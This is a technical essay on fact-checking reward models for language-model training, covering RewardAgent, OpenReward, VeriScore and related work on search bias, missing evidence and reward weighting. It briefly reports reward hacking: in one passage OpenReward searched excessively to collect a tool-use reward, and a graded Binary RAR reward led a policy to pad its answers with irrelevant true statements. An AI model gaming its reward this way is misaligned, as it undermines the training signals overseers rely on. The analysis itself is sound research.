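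The story was not the only thing that changed, however. The second prompt tells the judge to consider more than factual correctness, including whether the answer uses the story's key terms and preserves its nuances. The score is then multiplied by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{v_r}{v_c}\right)$$

where v_r and v_c are the shares of words in the rejected and chosen answers that belong to runs of three or more words copied from the story. If that share is 20% for the chosen answer and 8% for the rejected one, a perfect score of 1 becomes 0.4, and an accurate paraphrase counts as wrong. The rise from 11% to 33% is therefore partly a stricter standard, and the share of real errors that the first score missed must be smaller than the gap suggests.

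Even so, the comparison without the story had an advantage that RewardAgent lacks, because one of the two answers was a reference answer. Agreement with a reference answer is some evidence that the other answer is correct. When both answers come from the same model, they may agree only because they make the same mistake.

Yamamoto and Kawahara chose between the two scores according to the question. They used the score without a source for questions about a single fact, such as which football club a player belonged to in a given year, because a wrong answer clearly conflicts with the right one. Two answers about motives or the causes of events can give different reasons without contradicting each other, and only the source can show which reasons are right. An empty list from RewardAgent's prompt is therefore more reassuring for two short answers about a date than for two long explanations.

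## Turning differences into searches and evidence

In RewardAgent, the model that lists the differences then writes a search query for each one. Peng and colleagues' prompt for this step contains the user's question and the list of inconsistencies, but not the two answers. Each query has to be "specific and targeted, aiming to verify or disprove the conflicting points". The question matters because an item on the list may be as bare as "1912 versus 1921", which doesn't identify the event to search for.

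RewardAgent runs each query once and cannot correct a poor one, so the first wording matters more than in methods that can search again. The prompt in *FactBench* (2024) shows the model its earlier queries and their results, then has it write a new query to find what they missed. In *FIRE* (2024), the model reads the evidence collected so far and either gives a verdict on the claim or writes one more Google query.

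### Neutral and leading queries

Suppose answer A says that an invented bridge, the Harrow Bridge, opened in 1912, and answer B says 1921. B is right, and 1912 is the year construction began. The model might write either of these queries:

> Neutral: year the Harrow Bridge opened

> Leading: Harrow Bridge opened 1912

Any page that gives the opening date is a good match for the neutral query. The leading query also contains "1912", which a correct page may not mention. That query matches pages about the start of construction, old articles predicting a 1912 opening, and websites that repeat A's mistake. If such pages fill the top results, the verifier reads several texts that mention 1912 and none that mention 1921, and will probably pick A.

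This is easy to see in a search engine that counts matching words. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that dense retrievers also favour literal matches over paraphrases, although they should depend less on exact wording because they compare lists of numbers computed from the query and each document. It also reports that superficial features like this often affect the ranking more than whether a document contains the answer. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) lists three other biases from the same research: towards short documents, towards facts near the beginning, and towards documents that repeat the names in the query.

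Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how much a presupposed answer can distort a search. They gave models questions about fictional people and events, along with a keyword search over a small collection that supported a right and a wrong answer equally. Each model received about 200 questions twice, once with the question alone and once with a wrong guess that the user asked it to check.

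| Model | Accuracy lost with the wrong guess | Drop in how often search found evidence for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 55.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 points | 41.0 points |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 points | 0.0 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Luna repeated the guessed name in its queries more often, which in a keyword search can be enough to bring up documents that support the guess. Haiku found the opposing evidence as often as before but still lost accuracy. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) also distinguishes bias in selecting evidence from bias in interpreting it. Better queries can fix only the selection bias. Because the guess came from the user, some of the loss may reflect deference rather than poor searching.

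Instructions can help, though not reliably. When Xiao and Yu told the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, accuracy rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next, but fell by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5.

Difference-only checking makes neutral queries easier to write, because two conflicting values show what to leave out. Removing "1912" and "1921" leaves the question of when the bridge opened. A fact-checker that takes one claim at a time starts from a statement that already contains an answer. One-sided claims have the same problem, since a query about the invented lighthouse fire almost has to mention a fire. RewardAgent's prompt does not make full use of this advantage, because it has no instruction to leave out the disputed values, and its instruction to "verify or disprove" could easily lead the model to include one.

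Search results may be biased toward one answer even when the query is neutral. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight dense retrievers on pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer they gave, and measured how strongly the language model inside each retriever favored one answer over the other. The more strongly the model favored an answer, the higher the retriever tended to rank the sentence containing it, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. The tendency was weaker but still present when that sentence stated the wrong relation, such as where a person died when the query was about where they were born. The sentences came from templates, and the study did not test Google. Still, a developer who searches a private document store with one of these retrievers may get results that are not fully independent of what a language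 model already favors.

A query can also be neutral but too broad. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a fact-checker that rates its confidence in each claim and searches only when it is unsure. Its verdicts were correct for 85.1% of high-confidence claims and 80.4% of low-confidence ones, but only 67.3% of medium-confidence ones. The researchers suggest that medium-confidence claims seem familiar to the model, so it writes a vague query. Low-confidence claims often contain unusual names or technical terms, which make the query narrower. A vague query for "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922" may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and the model may then misread the year. The query "which year's Nobel Prize in Physics did Einstein receive" would be both neutral and specific.

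### Google or the model's memory

By default, RewardAgent does not search the web, and the language model supplies the evidence from its parametric knowledge. When RewardAgent does search, it gets Google results through the Serper API. Both kinds of evidence appear under the same heading in the verification prompt, and the verifier cannot tell from the prompt's fixed wording whether the text came from a web page or from a model's memory.

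Leading questions make recalled evidence less reliable too. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples in which a model answers an open question correctly but gets the same fact wrong in a yes-or-no question, because it tends to agree with the question's wording. "When did the Harrow Bridge open?" is therefore safer than "Did the Harrow Bridge open in 1912?"

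Peng and colleagues compared Google with the other evidence source on RM-Bench and on the knowledge portion of JudgeBench, another benchmark of answer pairs, some of which differ in factual correctness. The figures are the percentage of pairs for which RewardAgent chose the better answer.

| Model | Evidence | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Recalled | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 |
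| GPT-4o mini | Google | 84.2 | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Recalled | 79.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Google | 76.0 | 49.9 | 55.2 |

Search made the results worse in five of the six comparisons. The largest loss was 7.5 points, for GPT-4o mini on JudgeBench, and the only gain was 2.3 points, for Llama 3 8B on the same benchmark.

Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results may have contained noise or irrelevant information, and they leave a detailed analysis to future work. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer questions itself. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 57.5% without search to 71.7% with Wikipedia, 71.0% with live web search, and 69.3% with a noisy web collection that excluded Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini can evidently benefit from imperfect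 results, at least when it can search up to ten times per question. In RewardAgent it gets one query per dispute, so a vague or leading query may do more harm than noise.

Another possibility is that GPT-4o mini already knew most of the disputed facts, so search would have little to add and could still introduce errors. This fits the JudgeBench results, where search helped only Llama 3 8B, the weaker model, but not the RM-Bench results, where Llama lost 3.3 and 3.6 points and GPT-4o mini only 1.8 and 0.5. Perhaps Llama was also worse at finding the relevant sentence in search results.

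Some of the differences may be due to chance. Switching to Google also changed GPT-4o mini's scores on IFBench, whose pairs test whether answers follow instructions about length, format and the like. Its score fell from 78.7% to 68.1% on the 47 easiest pairs and rose from 69.2% to 80.5% on the 133 pairs of medium difficulty. Factual evidence should matter little for such pairs, so these swings suggest that the scores are unstable on small sets. The comparison suggests that recalled evidence was good enough for these benchmarks. Questions about obscure people or events after the model's training would be a harder test.

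### The risks of each source

The main danger of recalled evidence is that the verifier may repeat the same falsehood as the policy. If both learned incorrectly that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1912, the verifier will produce "evidence" for that date and reward the wrong answer, and training on such rewards would reinforce the error. A verifier from a different model family should share fewer of the policy's mistakes, as Tan and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Qwen suggests. Peng and colleagues used different models in their DPO experiments, with Zephyr-7B as the policy and Llama 3 8B as the main verifier, but two models can still have learned the same popular misconception.

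Models judging from memory also accept claims too readily. Zheng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8, working without search, accepted 68.8% of the unsupported claims in one benchmark and 42.1% in another, though some of those claims may be true but unconfirmed. This tendency does less harm with disputed claims, since a verifier cannot consistently accept both 1912 and 1921, but a verifier that tends to agree will probably accept a one-sided claim such as the lighthouse fire.

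Search can bring in facts that neither the policy nor the verifier knows, and a person can inspect the pages afterwards. But the verifier then depends on what the search engine ranks highly, and the results can change from day to day unless developers cache the documents in advance. The order of results can also matter. Xiao and Yu put two conflicting documents on the same results page and swapped their positions. Putting the wrong document first made nine of ten models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, only one showed a detectable effect. RewardAgent gives its verifier all the evidence in one prompt, which is closer to the second arrangement, so the verifier should be less sensitive to order.

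### A reward model that decides when to search

When RewardAgent uses Google, it has to write a query for every inconsistency on its list, even when the model could answer correctly without searching. In the judge built by Findeis and colleagues, a language model instead first selects the tools that would help with a pair, such as web search or running code, and the system uses an ordinary judge if none seems useful. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses reinforcement learning to train a reward model to choose when and what to search.

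OpenReward, which is based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads a question and two long answers, reasons in text, and can pause to search. In the version revised in 2026, it can search Wikipedia, research papers on arXiv, or the medical literature in PubMed. After reading the results, it can search again or name the better answer.

Its training reward has two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}(R_{\text{verdict}} > 0) \cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

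R_verdict is 1 if the model picks the answer labelled as better and 0 otherwise. R_tool is 1 if the model chooses an appropriate search tool and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. The total reward is therefore 1.5 for a correct verdict with an appropriate search, 1 for a correct verdict without one, and 0 for a wrong verdict. Training uses GRPO, with five judgements of each pair as the group.

Hu and colleagues tested why both parts are needed. When they rewarded only the verdict, the model avoided searching, guessed instead, and was less accurate. When they rewarded tool use even after a wrong verdict, the model searched excessively, because it could collect that part of the reward without judging correctly. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Doubling λ made no significant difference.

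OpenReward does not list the differences between the answers first, so its searches are not limited to them. In one published example, the question is how foreign influences shaped Romania's cultural identity. OpenReward searches Wikipedia for "foreign influences on Romanian culture", finds material about Slavic influences that is consistent with answer A, and chooses A because it is more detailed. This choice matches the label, and Hu and colleagues present it as a success. But the query was too broad to settle any particular disagreement, and the search revealed no error in B. The model's instructions also list clarity, completeness and helpfulness as criteria alongside factual correctness, so a correct verdict does not necessarily mean it identified the more factual answer.

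### How OpenReward's training pairs affect its scores

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs many pairs of answers in which the better one is known. Hu and colleagues produced more than 27,000 such pairs without human labelling. They gave a language model a document, such as a Wikipedia passage or a research paper, and had it write a question that could be answered from the document. The same model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without it. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one.

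They made 2,000 test pairs in the same way, covering Wikipedia topics, scientific research and medicine. OpenReward scored between 90% and 93% on the three sets, averaging 91.33%. It scored lower on pairs from other sources.

| Test | OpenReward's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' own three sets (average) | 91.33% |
| PandaLM | 79.42% |
| RewardBench | 77.66% |
| UltraFeedback | 75.18% |

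Part of this gap may come from how the pairs were made. An answer written with a document can differ from one written without it in ways unrelated to accuracy, so a judge could guess which writer had the document without checking any claims. In one published pair, the question is about a classifier for French literary texts. One answer opens by saying that "the provided information does not discuss" the subject, then relies on general knowledge. The other names the DEFT 2014 challenge, which the question never mentions.

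The results for RM-R1, a reward model that reasons before its verdict but cannot search, support the same conclusion. Training it on the same 27,000 pairs raised its accuracy on the in-domain tests from about 54% to 68%. It must have learned to recognise the better answers from the text alone, although some of what it learned may be skill in judging long answers. OpenReward still scored 23 points higher, so textual clues are unlikely to explain its whole result, unless OpenReward's training made it better at exploiting them.

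The search tools may have made these tests easier too. They cover the same kinds of sources the questions came from, so OpenReward could sometimes find the original document, or a similar one, and choose the answer that resembled it. For a real user's question, such a document may not exist. The labels are also indirect, because they record which answer was written with the document, and no step confirms that the other answer contained an error.

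OpenReward's lower scores on the other benchmarks are a better guide to how it would perform on unfamiliar pairs. However, they do not measure factual accuracy alone, because those benchmarks include pairs in which one answer is better for reasons other than accuracy, and search helps less with these. On UltraFeedback, OpenReward led RM-R1, which scored 68.87%, by about six points.

Hu and colleagues also ran a small test that did not depend on their synthetic labels. Three volunteers rated the models' judgements on 30 cases from each of five datasets, on a scale from 1 to 3. OpenReward averaged 2.83 for factuality, compared with 2.47 for DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model used without search, and 1.73 for RM-R1.

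## What happens when evidence is missing or misleading

Searches often fail to settle a dispute, as the many inconclusive results in the VeriScore study suggest. A difference check needs a rule for such cases and some protection against evidence that is clear but wrong.

### Ways that evidence can fail

Take the Harrow Bridge again. Answer A says it opened in 1912, answer B says 1921, and B is right.

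The search may return only pages about other bridges, or pages about this one that give no date, which leaves the dispute unresolved. Missing evidence is fairly easy to notice in search results but harder to notice in evidence recalled by a language model, RewardAgent's default, because the model may make up a date.

The search may find evidence for only one side of a disputed claim. If one answer gives 1912 and another gives 1921, a newspaper report that supports 1921 is enough, because it also counts against 1912. A one-sided claim appears in only one answer, so there is no competing claim for evidence to support. If only one answer mentions a lighthouse fire and the search finds no mention of it, the fire may be made up, or the web may lack a record of it.

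Sources can also conflict, with one page giving 1912 and another 1921. Sometimes both are accurate but describe different events. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a document correctly says that the novel *1984* was published in 1949, and an answer based on it wrongly says that George Orwell wrote the book that year. He wrote it in 1948. If another answer said 1948, a verifier that only matched years against the document would pick the wrong answer.

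Outdated sources are harder to detect because they look like good evidence. Hu and colleagues' OpenReward system searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. If two answers disagree about who holds a record that was broken in 2021, that copy will clearly support the previous holder. A policy with more recent training data would then lose reward for being up to date.

The last case is a widely copied error. If twenty websites copied the wrong year, 1912, from one page, the search results will all agree on it. The copies add no evidence beyond the original, but a verifier given only the text can't easily tell them from independent reports, and searching again will probably find more copies.

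In the last two cases, and in the *1984* example, an answer can agree with its sources and still be false. Ma and colleagues tried to teach a reward model this distinction. They took 2,133 queries from Tencent's search engine, with answers and supporting documents. One group of annotators marked whether each sentence of an answer agreed with the documents. A different annotator then judged whether the sentence was true, also using web searches and reference works. The reward model learned to follow the same steps, first comparing a sentence with the documents and then reasoning about whether it was true.

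Asking a verifier to question its sources helped a little. The best version scored 0.34 at finding incorrect sentences, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.32 for a model trained only on whether sentences were correct. It picked out the worst of about four answers 36.9% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the other model. The approach is therefore reasonable, but it is far from solving the problem.

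### Rules for claims that the evidence does not settle

VeriScore treats an unconfirmed claim like a false one. Binary RAR, an all-or-nothing reward from Chen and colleagues, instead passes any answer that the documents do not contradict. A third option is to count an unsettled claim for neither side.

The table shows how these rules score single claims. A claim earns a point if it counts as true and loses a point if it counts as false.

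| What the search finds | Unsupported counts as false | Uncontradicted counts as true | Unsettled counts for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a disputed date | Both answers lose a point | Both answers gain a point | No change |
| Support for one disputed date | The supported answer wins | The supported answer wins | The supported answer wins |
| Nothing about a one-sided claim | The answer with the claim loses a point | The answer with the claim gains a point | No change |

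For a disputed claim, all three rules treat the two dates alike, so they pick the same winner or none. The choice of rule matters when only one answer makes a claim. If B adds that a fire closed the lighthouse, and the search finds nothing, the first rule penalizes B and the second rewards it. Penalizing B is correct if it invented the fire, but a mistake if the only record of the fire is in a local archive.

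Counting unsupported claims as false favours answers that say less or stick to well-documented facts, while counting uncontradicted claims as true favours details that no one can check. Binary RAR uses a version of the second rule with a maximum reward of 1, so adding a detail can't raise the reward above that, but an invented detail doesn't lower it if no document contradicts it.

Chen and colleagues reduce the risk of missing evidence by filtering their prompts. Before training, they search Google with a reference answer to each prompt, store up to ten pages, and discard the prompt if they have fewer than three documents. This guards against having no evidence at all, but works less well against claims the policy invents, because pages found with the reference answer may not cover them. They acknowledge that the stored pages may miss some information, but expect them to expose most incorrect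 answers.

They also tested a graded version of the rule, in which the reward was the share of an answer's claims that the documents did not contradict. If a search returned only irrelevant documents, every answer got the same reward, so the failed search did no harm. But the policy still learned to exploit the reward by making correct statements that were less relevant to the prompt, and its answers did worse on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares the general quality of answers.

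Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) use the third rule in *LLM-as-an-Improver*. Their system compares candidate solutions to programming and reasoning problems one requirement at a time. The verifier chooses A, B or a tie, and is prompted to choose a tie if the evidence is missing, ambiguous or uncited. It makes each comparison twice, once with each answer first. The system does not search the web, so its only evidence is the candidates' own text and, for code, the results of public tests.

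To prefer one candidate, the verifier must cite at least one piece of evidence from each. This rule would need to change for factual disputes. It is easy to meet when a candidate's own text counts as evidence. With web pages as evidence, the verifier would have to declare the Harrow Bridge dispute a tie, even though the newspaper report alone is enough to settle it.

After a tie, DDRG falls back on the original vote among its reasoning traces. A reward signal could similarly fall back on the ordinary preference-trained reward model, which always gives a result and whose biases developers roughly know. But the factuality check is meant to correct those biases, so answers would win on length and confident wording in the cases where no one can check the facts.

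### When the verifier has to choose

Hu and colleagues limit how many searches OpenReward can make for each pair of answers, and its final output has to name one of the two. Training did not reward it for reporting that the evidence was insufficient, so guessing is always its best strategy in those cases.

RewardAgent's verifier has a similar problem. Peng and colleagues prompt it to decide which answer is more factual "based on the supporting information" and require a score for each. The prompt has no "cannot tell" option and no instruction for irrelevant or contradictory results. The verifier could give both answers the same score, but the prompt doesn't suggest this, and its wording implies that one answer is more factual.

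Without useful evidence, the model's scores can depend on what it learned about the subject in training, which may be correct, and on the style of the answers, since the prompt contains both in full. A detailed, assured answer can look more factual than a brief one.

Style can badly mislead a judge that doesn't check facts. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge the pairs in RM-Bench without a factuality check. It chose the better answer in 60.5% of the normal pairs but only 15.0% of the hard ones, in which the better answer always has the plainer style. GPT-4o mini is an old model and the hard pairs are an extreme case, but the result shows that judging without checking facts can be much less accurate than choosing at random.

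### What guessing costs

In a simple model of missing and misleading evidence, two answers make conflicting claims, exactly one of which is true. The search finds support for the true claim with probability 0.7 and, independently, for the false one with probability 0.05. A pair counts as decided if the evidence supports exactly one of the claims.

The search finds support for only the true claim with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, and for only the false one with probability 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. So evidence settles 68% of pairs, and 0.665/0.68 = 97.8% of those correctly. In the remaining 32%, the search usually finds support for neither claim (28.5% of all pairs) and occasionally for both (3.5%).

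If the verifier has to choose in those cases too, the total depends on how well it guesses. A coin flip adds half of the 32%, so the total is 66.5 + 16 = 82.5%. If style misleads the verifier so that only 40% of its guesses are right, the total is 66.5 + 12.8 = 79.3%.

For obscure facts, suppose the search supports the true claim with probability 0.3 instead of 0.7. For a popular error, suppose it supports the true claim with probability 0.3 and the false one with probability 0.6.

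| | Well-documented fact | Obscure fact | Popular error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search supports the true claim | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Search supports the false claim | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| Evidence decides the pair | 68% | 32% | 54% |
| Correct when evidence decides | 97.8% | 89.1% | 22.2% |
| Correct overall, coin flip for the rest | 82.5% | 62.5% | 35.0% |
| Correct overall, 40% of guesses right | 79.3% | 55.7% | 30.4% |

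For obscure facts, verdicts based on evidence are still correct 89% of the time, but the evidence settles fewer than a third of the pairs. The verifier has to guess on the rest, so the quality of its guesses matters more than the quality of the search. If it guessed as badly as GPT-4o mini judged the hard pairs, only 38.7% of the verdicts on obscure facts would be correct, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

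When the evidence repeats a popular error, the verifier reaches a verdict on more than half of the pairs, and most of those verdicts are wrong. Allowing the verifier to report uncertainty does not help, because nothing in the evidence indicates that the verdict is uncertain.

Counting unsupported claims as false is risky, as the same numbers show. For a well-documented subject, the search fails to support 30% of true claims and 95% of false ones. If true and false claims are equally common, an unsupported claim is false 76% of the time (0.95/1.25). For an obscure subject, the search fails to support 70% of true claims and still 95% of false ones, so an unsupported claim is false only 58% of the time (0.95/1.65), which is barely better than chance. VeriScore's rule treats unsupported claims about a Nobel Prize and a village lighthouse alike, even though a failed search is fairly good evidence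 against the first and very weak evidence against the second.

These probabilities are invented, and real ones would vary by question. The assumption that the two events are independent is also doubtful, because a subject with many pages may have more pages supporting each side. That would make conflicts more common.

### How much the source and the checker matter

Amatya and colleagues measured the effect of changing the evidence while keeping the answers fixed. The answers were biographies written by a base model and by versions of it trained for factuality. VeriScore checked their claims against web search, and then the same verifier checked the same claims against the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

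When Wikipedia replaced web search as the source of evidence, precision fell by about twenty percentage points for every model that wrote long answers. The base model's score fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. The verdict stayed the same for about three quarters of the claims. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while nearly all the claims with support in Wikipedia also had it on the web. So a large share of the claims counted as unsupported under Wikipedia did have support on the web, but the Wikipedia article either left them out or stated them somewhere that the search did not retrieve.

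The ranking of the models also changed with the evidence source. The models trained with FLAME and with the three-term reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* both scored below the base model with web evidence and above it with Wikipedia, though with Wikipedia only the three-term reward model's lead was statistically significant. Conclusions about which training method worked would therefore depend on the source used.

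In a more reassuring test from the same study, Amatya and colleagues compared a publicly released model, trained with a method called FactAlign, with the model it started from. The FactAlign model scored 2.68 points higher with web search and 3.13 points higher with a Wikipedia index from December 2021, so a difference between two models can persist when the evidence source changes. But both tests average over many prompts, so they are weak evidence about single pairs of answers.

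VeriScore can make errors in interpreting evidence as well as in finding it. To measure the interpretation errors, the two annotators who checked the 300 extracted claims also judged whether the evidence supported each one. They saw up to ten search results per claim, but not VeriScore's verdict. They marked each claim as supported, not supported, or impossible to tell from the evidence, and had to ignore their own knowledge. The audit therefore tests whether VeriScore interpreted the evidence correctly, but does not directly test whether the claims were true.

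The annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, counting "impossible to tell" as unsupported. On those claims, VeriScore gave the same verdict as the annotators 84% of the time. They agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, which means VeriScore missed support in the search results for about a third of the claims it rejected.

This can change a score considerably. If these rates applied to a biography with a measured precision of 35%, the evidence would actually support about 57% of its claims (0.97 × 35 + 0.35 × 65). The estimate is rough because the audit sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims from two kinds of prompt, and the rates exclude claims the annotators disagreed on.

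The uneven errors partly help difference-only checking, because finding support for one side can settle a disputed claim. If the verifier finds support for 1921, it doesn't also need to reject 1912. A check that picks a winner only after finding such support would rely on the kind of verdict that VeriScore mostly gets right. Missed support would then leave more pairs undecided and less often produce wrong winners. This protection is lost if the verifier has to pick a winner even without support, or if the check treats an unsupported claim that only one answer makes as an error.

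The pattern may depend on the source, though. When the same annotators judged the Wikipedia passages, they agreed with 76% of the acceptances and 78% of the rejections, so the acceptances were no longer more reliable than the rejections.

### Training labels and obscure facts

A wrong verdict in best-of-n selection affects one answer, but in training it becomes a label that the policy learns from. Wrong labels do more damage if they are all biased in the same direction.

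Missing evidence biases the labels towards well-documented claims. Suppose one answer adds that a lighthouse keeper later became the mayor of a large city, and the other adds the name of his assistant, which appears only in a parish register. If unsupported claims count as false, the first answer wins, even though both are accurate. Over many such pairs, the policy will learn to prefer facts that are easy to look up. This may be partly desirable, because models are also less likely to get obscure facts right. But the labels discourage obscure claims that the policy gets right as much as ones it makes up.

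The simplest remedy is to discard pairs when the evidence doesn't show which answer is right. With the probabilities from the table, a dataset might contain 1,000 pairs about well-documented facts and 1,000 about obscure ones. If the verifier must always choose and gets 40% of its guesses right, it mislabels 650 of the 2,000 pairs. If developers discard the undecided pairs, they keep 1,000, of which 50 are mislabeled. Label accuracy rises from 67.5% to 95%, but developers lose half the data.

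However, 680 of the 1,000 remaining pairs concern well-documented facts and only 320 concern obscure ones, although the original numbers were equal. Discarding pairs removes the bad labels on obscure subjects, but it also gives the policy less training on those subjects, which may be where it most needs to improve. Chen and colleagues' minimum of three documents has a similar effect, since it removes whole prompts about poorly documented subjects.

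Discarding also works only for training. In best-of-n selection, the user is waiting for an answer, so the system needs a fallback. If too many requirements remain unresolved, or no candidate scores well, Tomihari and Ichikawa's system writes new candidates and compares them with the current winner. For a factual question, a new answer could leave out the claim that no one can check, or say that it is uncertain.

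### Weighting by reliability

Instead of keeping or discarding each verdict, a reward can give it a weight. Tomihari and Ichikawa do this when they score a single candidate. For each requirement, the verifier gives probabilities that the candidate satisfies it, that it violates it, and that the evidence does not settle the question. Call these q_S, q_V and q_U. The judgement then gets the weight

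$$w = g\,(1 - q_U)\left(1 - \frac{H(q)}{\log 3}\right)$$

where g is 1 if the verifier based its judgement on the available evidence and 0 if it did not. H(q) is the entropy of the three probabilities, which is zero when one of them is 1 and reaches its maximum, log 3, when all three are equal. The weight multiplies log(q_S/q_V), which is positive if the judgement favours the candidate and negative if it does not.

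If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the weight is 0.61, and if they are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50, it is 0.07. Starting from an even score of 0.5, the first judgement raises the candidate's score to about 0.85 and the second to 0.52. The second judgement favours the candidate by four to one but has almost no effect, because the verifier assigned a probability of 0.50 to the question being open. A judgement with no basis in the evidence has no effect.

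Tomihari and Ichikawa describe the formula as a heuristic, because a verifier's stated probabilities may not match how often it is right. They tested it only as part of a larger system, so their results do not show how much the weighting helps.

*FARCA* (2026) uses reliability weights directly in a training reward. Each answer consists of reasoning and a final answer. The policy gets +1 or −1 for the format, +1 or −1 for the final answer, and a factual reward for the reasoning:

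$$R_{\text{fact}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \tilde{r}_k$$

Here n is the number of facts in the reasoning that the evidence could verify, and r̃_k is the score of fact k after weighting by reliability. The total reward is the sum of the three parts.

Suppose a supported fact scores +1 and an unsupported one scores −1, with each score multiplied by a reliability between 0 and 1. If a piece of reasoning has two supported facts, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and one unsupported fact, with a reliability of 0.2, its average score is (0.9 + 0.8 − 0.2)/3 = 0.50. Without the weights it would be 0.33, because the doubtful −1 would count as much as each of the more reliable +1s.

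When the reasoning contains no verifiable facts, *FARCA* sets the factual reward to zero. This value is neutral, so missing evidence does not count as an error. A policy can therefore avoid a negative factual reward by stating no verifiable facts.

The same idea would apply to preference pairs. If a label has probability p of being correct, a simple weight for its training loss is 2p − 1. A label chosen by coin flip then gets a weight of zero, which is the same as discarding the pair. In the earlier example, a label that the evidence decided would get a weight of 0.96 for a well-documented fact and 0.78 for an obscure one.

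These weights reduce the damage from doubtful labels, but they slightly strengthen the preference for well-documented subjects, because labels on obscure facts become rarer and get less weight. They also depend on an accurate estimate of p. If twenty websites repeat the wrong date for the Harrow Bridge, a verifier will probably estimate p close to 1, and the wrong label will get nearly full weight.

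## Turning verdicts into a reward

An accurate answer can still be unhelpful, so RewardAgent adds the verifier's scores to a score for general quality.

### Adding facts and preferences

Peng and colleagues define the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \cdot r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i \cdot a_i(x,y)$$

Here r_RM is the score from a preference-trained reward model, in this case ArmoRM. Each a_i is the score from one correctness check, and A_x is the set of checks that apply to the prompt. RewardAgent has two checks, the factuality check and one that has a language model write short Python programs to test explicit requirements such as length or format. The weights λ and w_i set how much each part counts, and Peng and colleagues set them all to 1.

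Equal weights do not mean equal influence, because the scores may be on different scales. If only the factuality check applies, B beats A when

$$w\,(a(B) - a(A)) > \lambda\,(r_{\text{RM}}(A) - r_{\text{RM}}(B))$$

Multiplying every preference score by ten would therefore make style count ten times as much.

The paper is inconsistent about the scale of the factual score. In the text it is "an integer score from 0 to 1", which allows only 0 and 1, but in the verification prompt it runs from 1 to 10. Peng and colleagues do not explain how they convert one into the other or give the range of ArmoRM's scores. Anyone reproducing the reward would have to look for these details in their released code.

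The choice can decide which answer wins. In the Harrow Bridge example, with invented scores, answer A has the wrong opening year but the better style, so its preference score is 0.8 and B's is 0.5. The verifier gives A 6 out of 10 for accuracy and B 8 out of 10.

| Factual score used | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given, from 1 to 10 | 6 + 0.8 = 6.8 | 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 | B, by 1.7 |
| Divided by 10 | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | A, by 0.1 |
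| 1 for the more factual answer, 0 for the other | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | B, by 0.7 |

If preference scores run from 0 to 1 and factual scores from 1 to 10, style does little more than break ties. This gives the verifier's guesses as much weight as its evidence-based scores, which is a problem even for factual questions, where the weighting may seem right. If the search finds nothing useful and the verifier gives the more polished answer 7 and the other 5, that two-point gap counts as much as one based on good evidence.

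### The router

RewardAgent chooses the checks with a router, a language model that reads the prompt but not the answers. Given a short description of each check, the router returns the labels of those to run. The factuality check is for prompts where the answer "potentially contains claims about factual information or world knowledge". The other check is for prompts with requirements such as length, keywords or format. The router can choose both checks, one, or neither.

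Suppose someone asks for a birthday toast to a friend who admires Marie Curie. The router might treat this as creative writing and skip the factuality check. The reward would then be the preference score alone, so a toast that dates her Nobel Prize in Chemistry to 1913 instead of 1911 would not be penalized for the error.

The opposite mistake is to check facts where there are none. Two stories about an imaginary kingdom may give its queen different names, and the model that looks for contradictions could list this as a factual dispute. The verifier would then score both stories for accuracy, and its arbitrary scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, could easily outweigh the preference score. Because the description covers any answer that "potentially" contains facts, a router that follows it closely should make this mistake more often than the first. Peng and colleagues got better results when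 they chose the checks themselves, so the router's mistakes matter in practice.

A developer should run the router once per prompt and apply its decision to every answer to that prompt. Each check adds points, so an answer that went through the factuality check would have an unfair advantage over one that did not.

### One score per answer

The formula treats the reward as a property of a single answer, but the factual score comes from a comparison. B might score 8 against A because it has the right opening year, and 4 against a third answer, C, because it has the wrong designer. The two scores are based on evidence about different claims, so they are not comparable.

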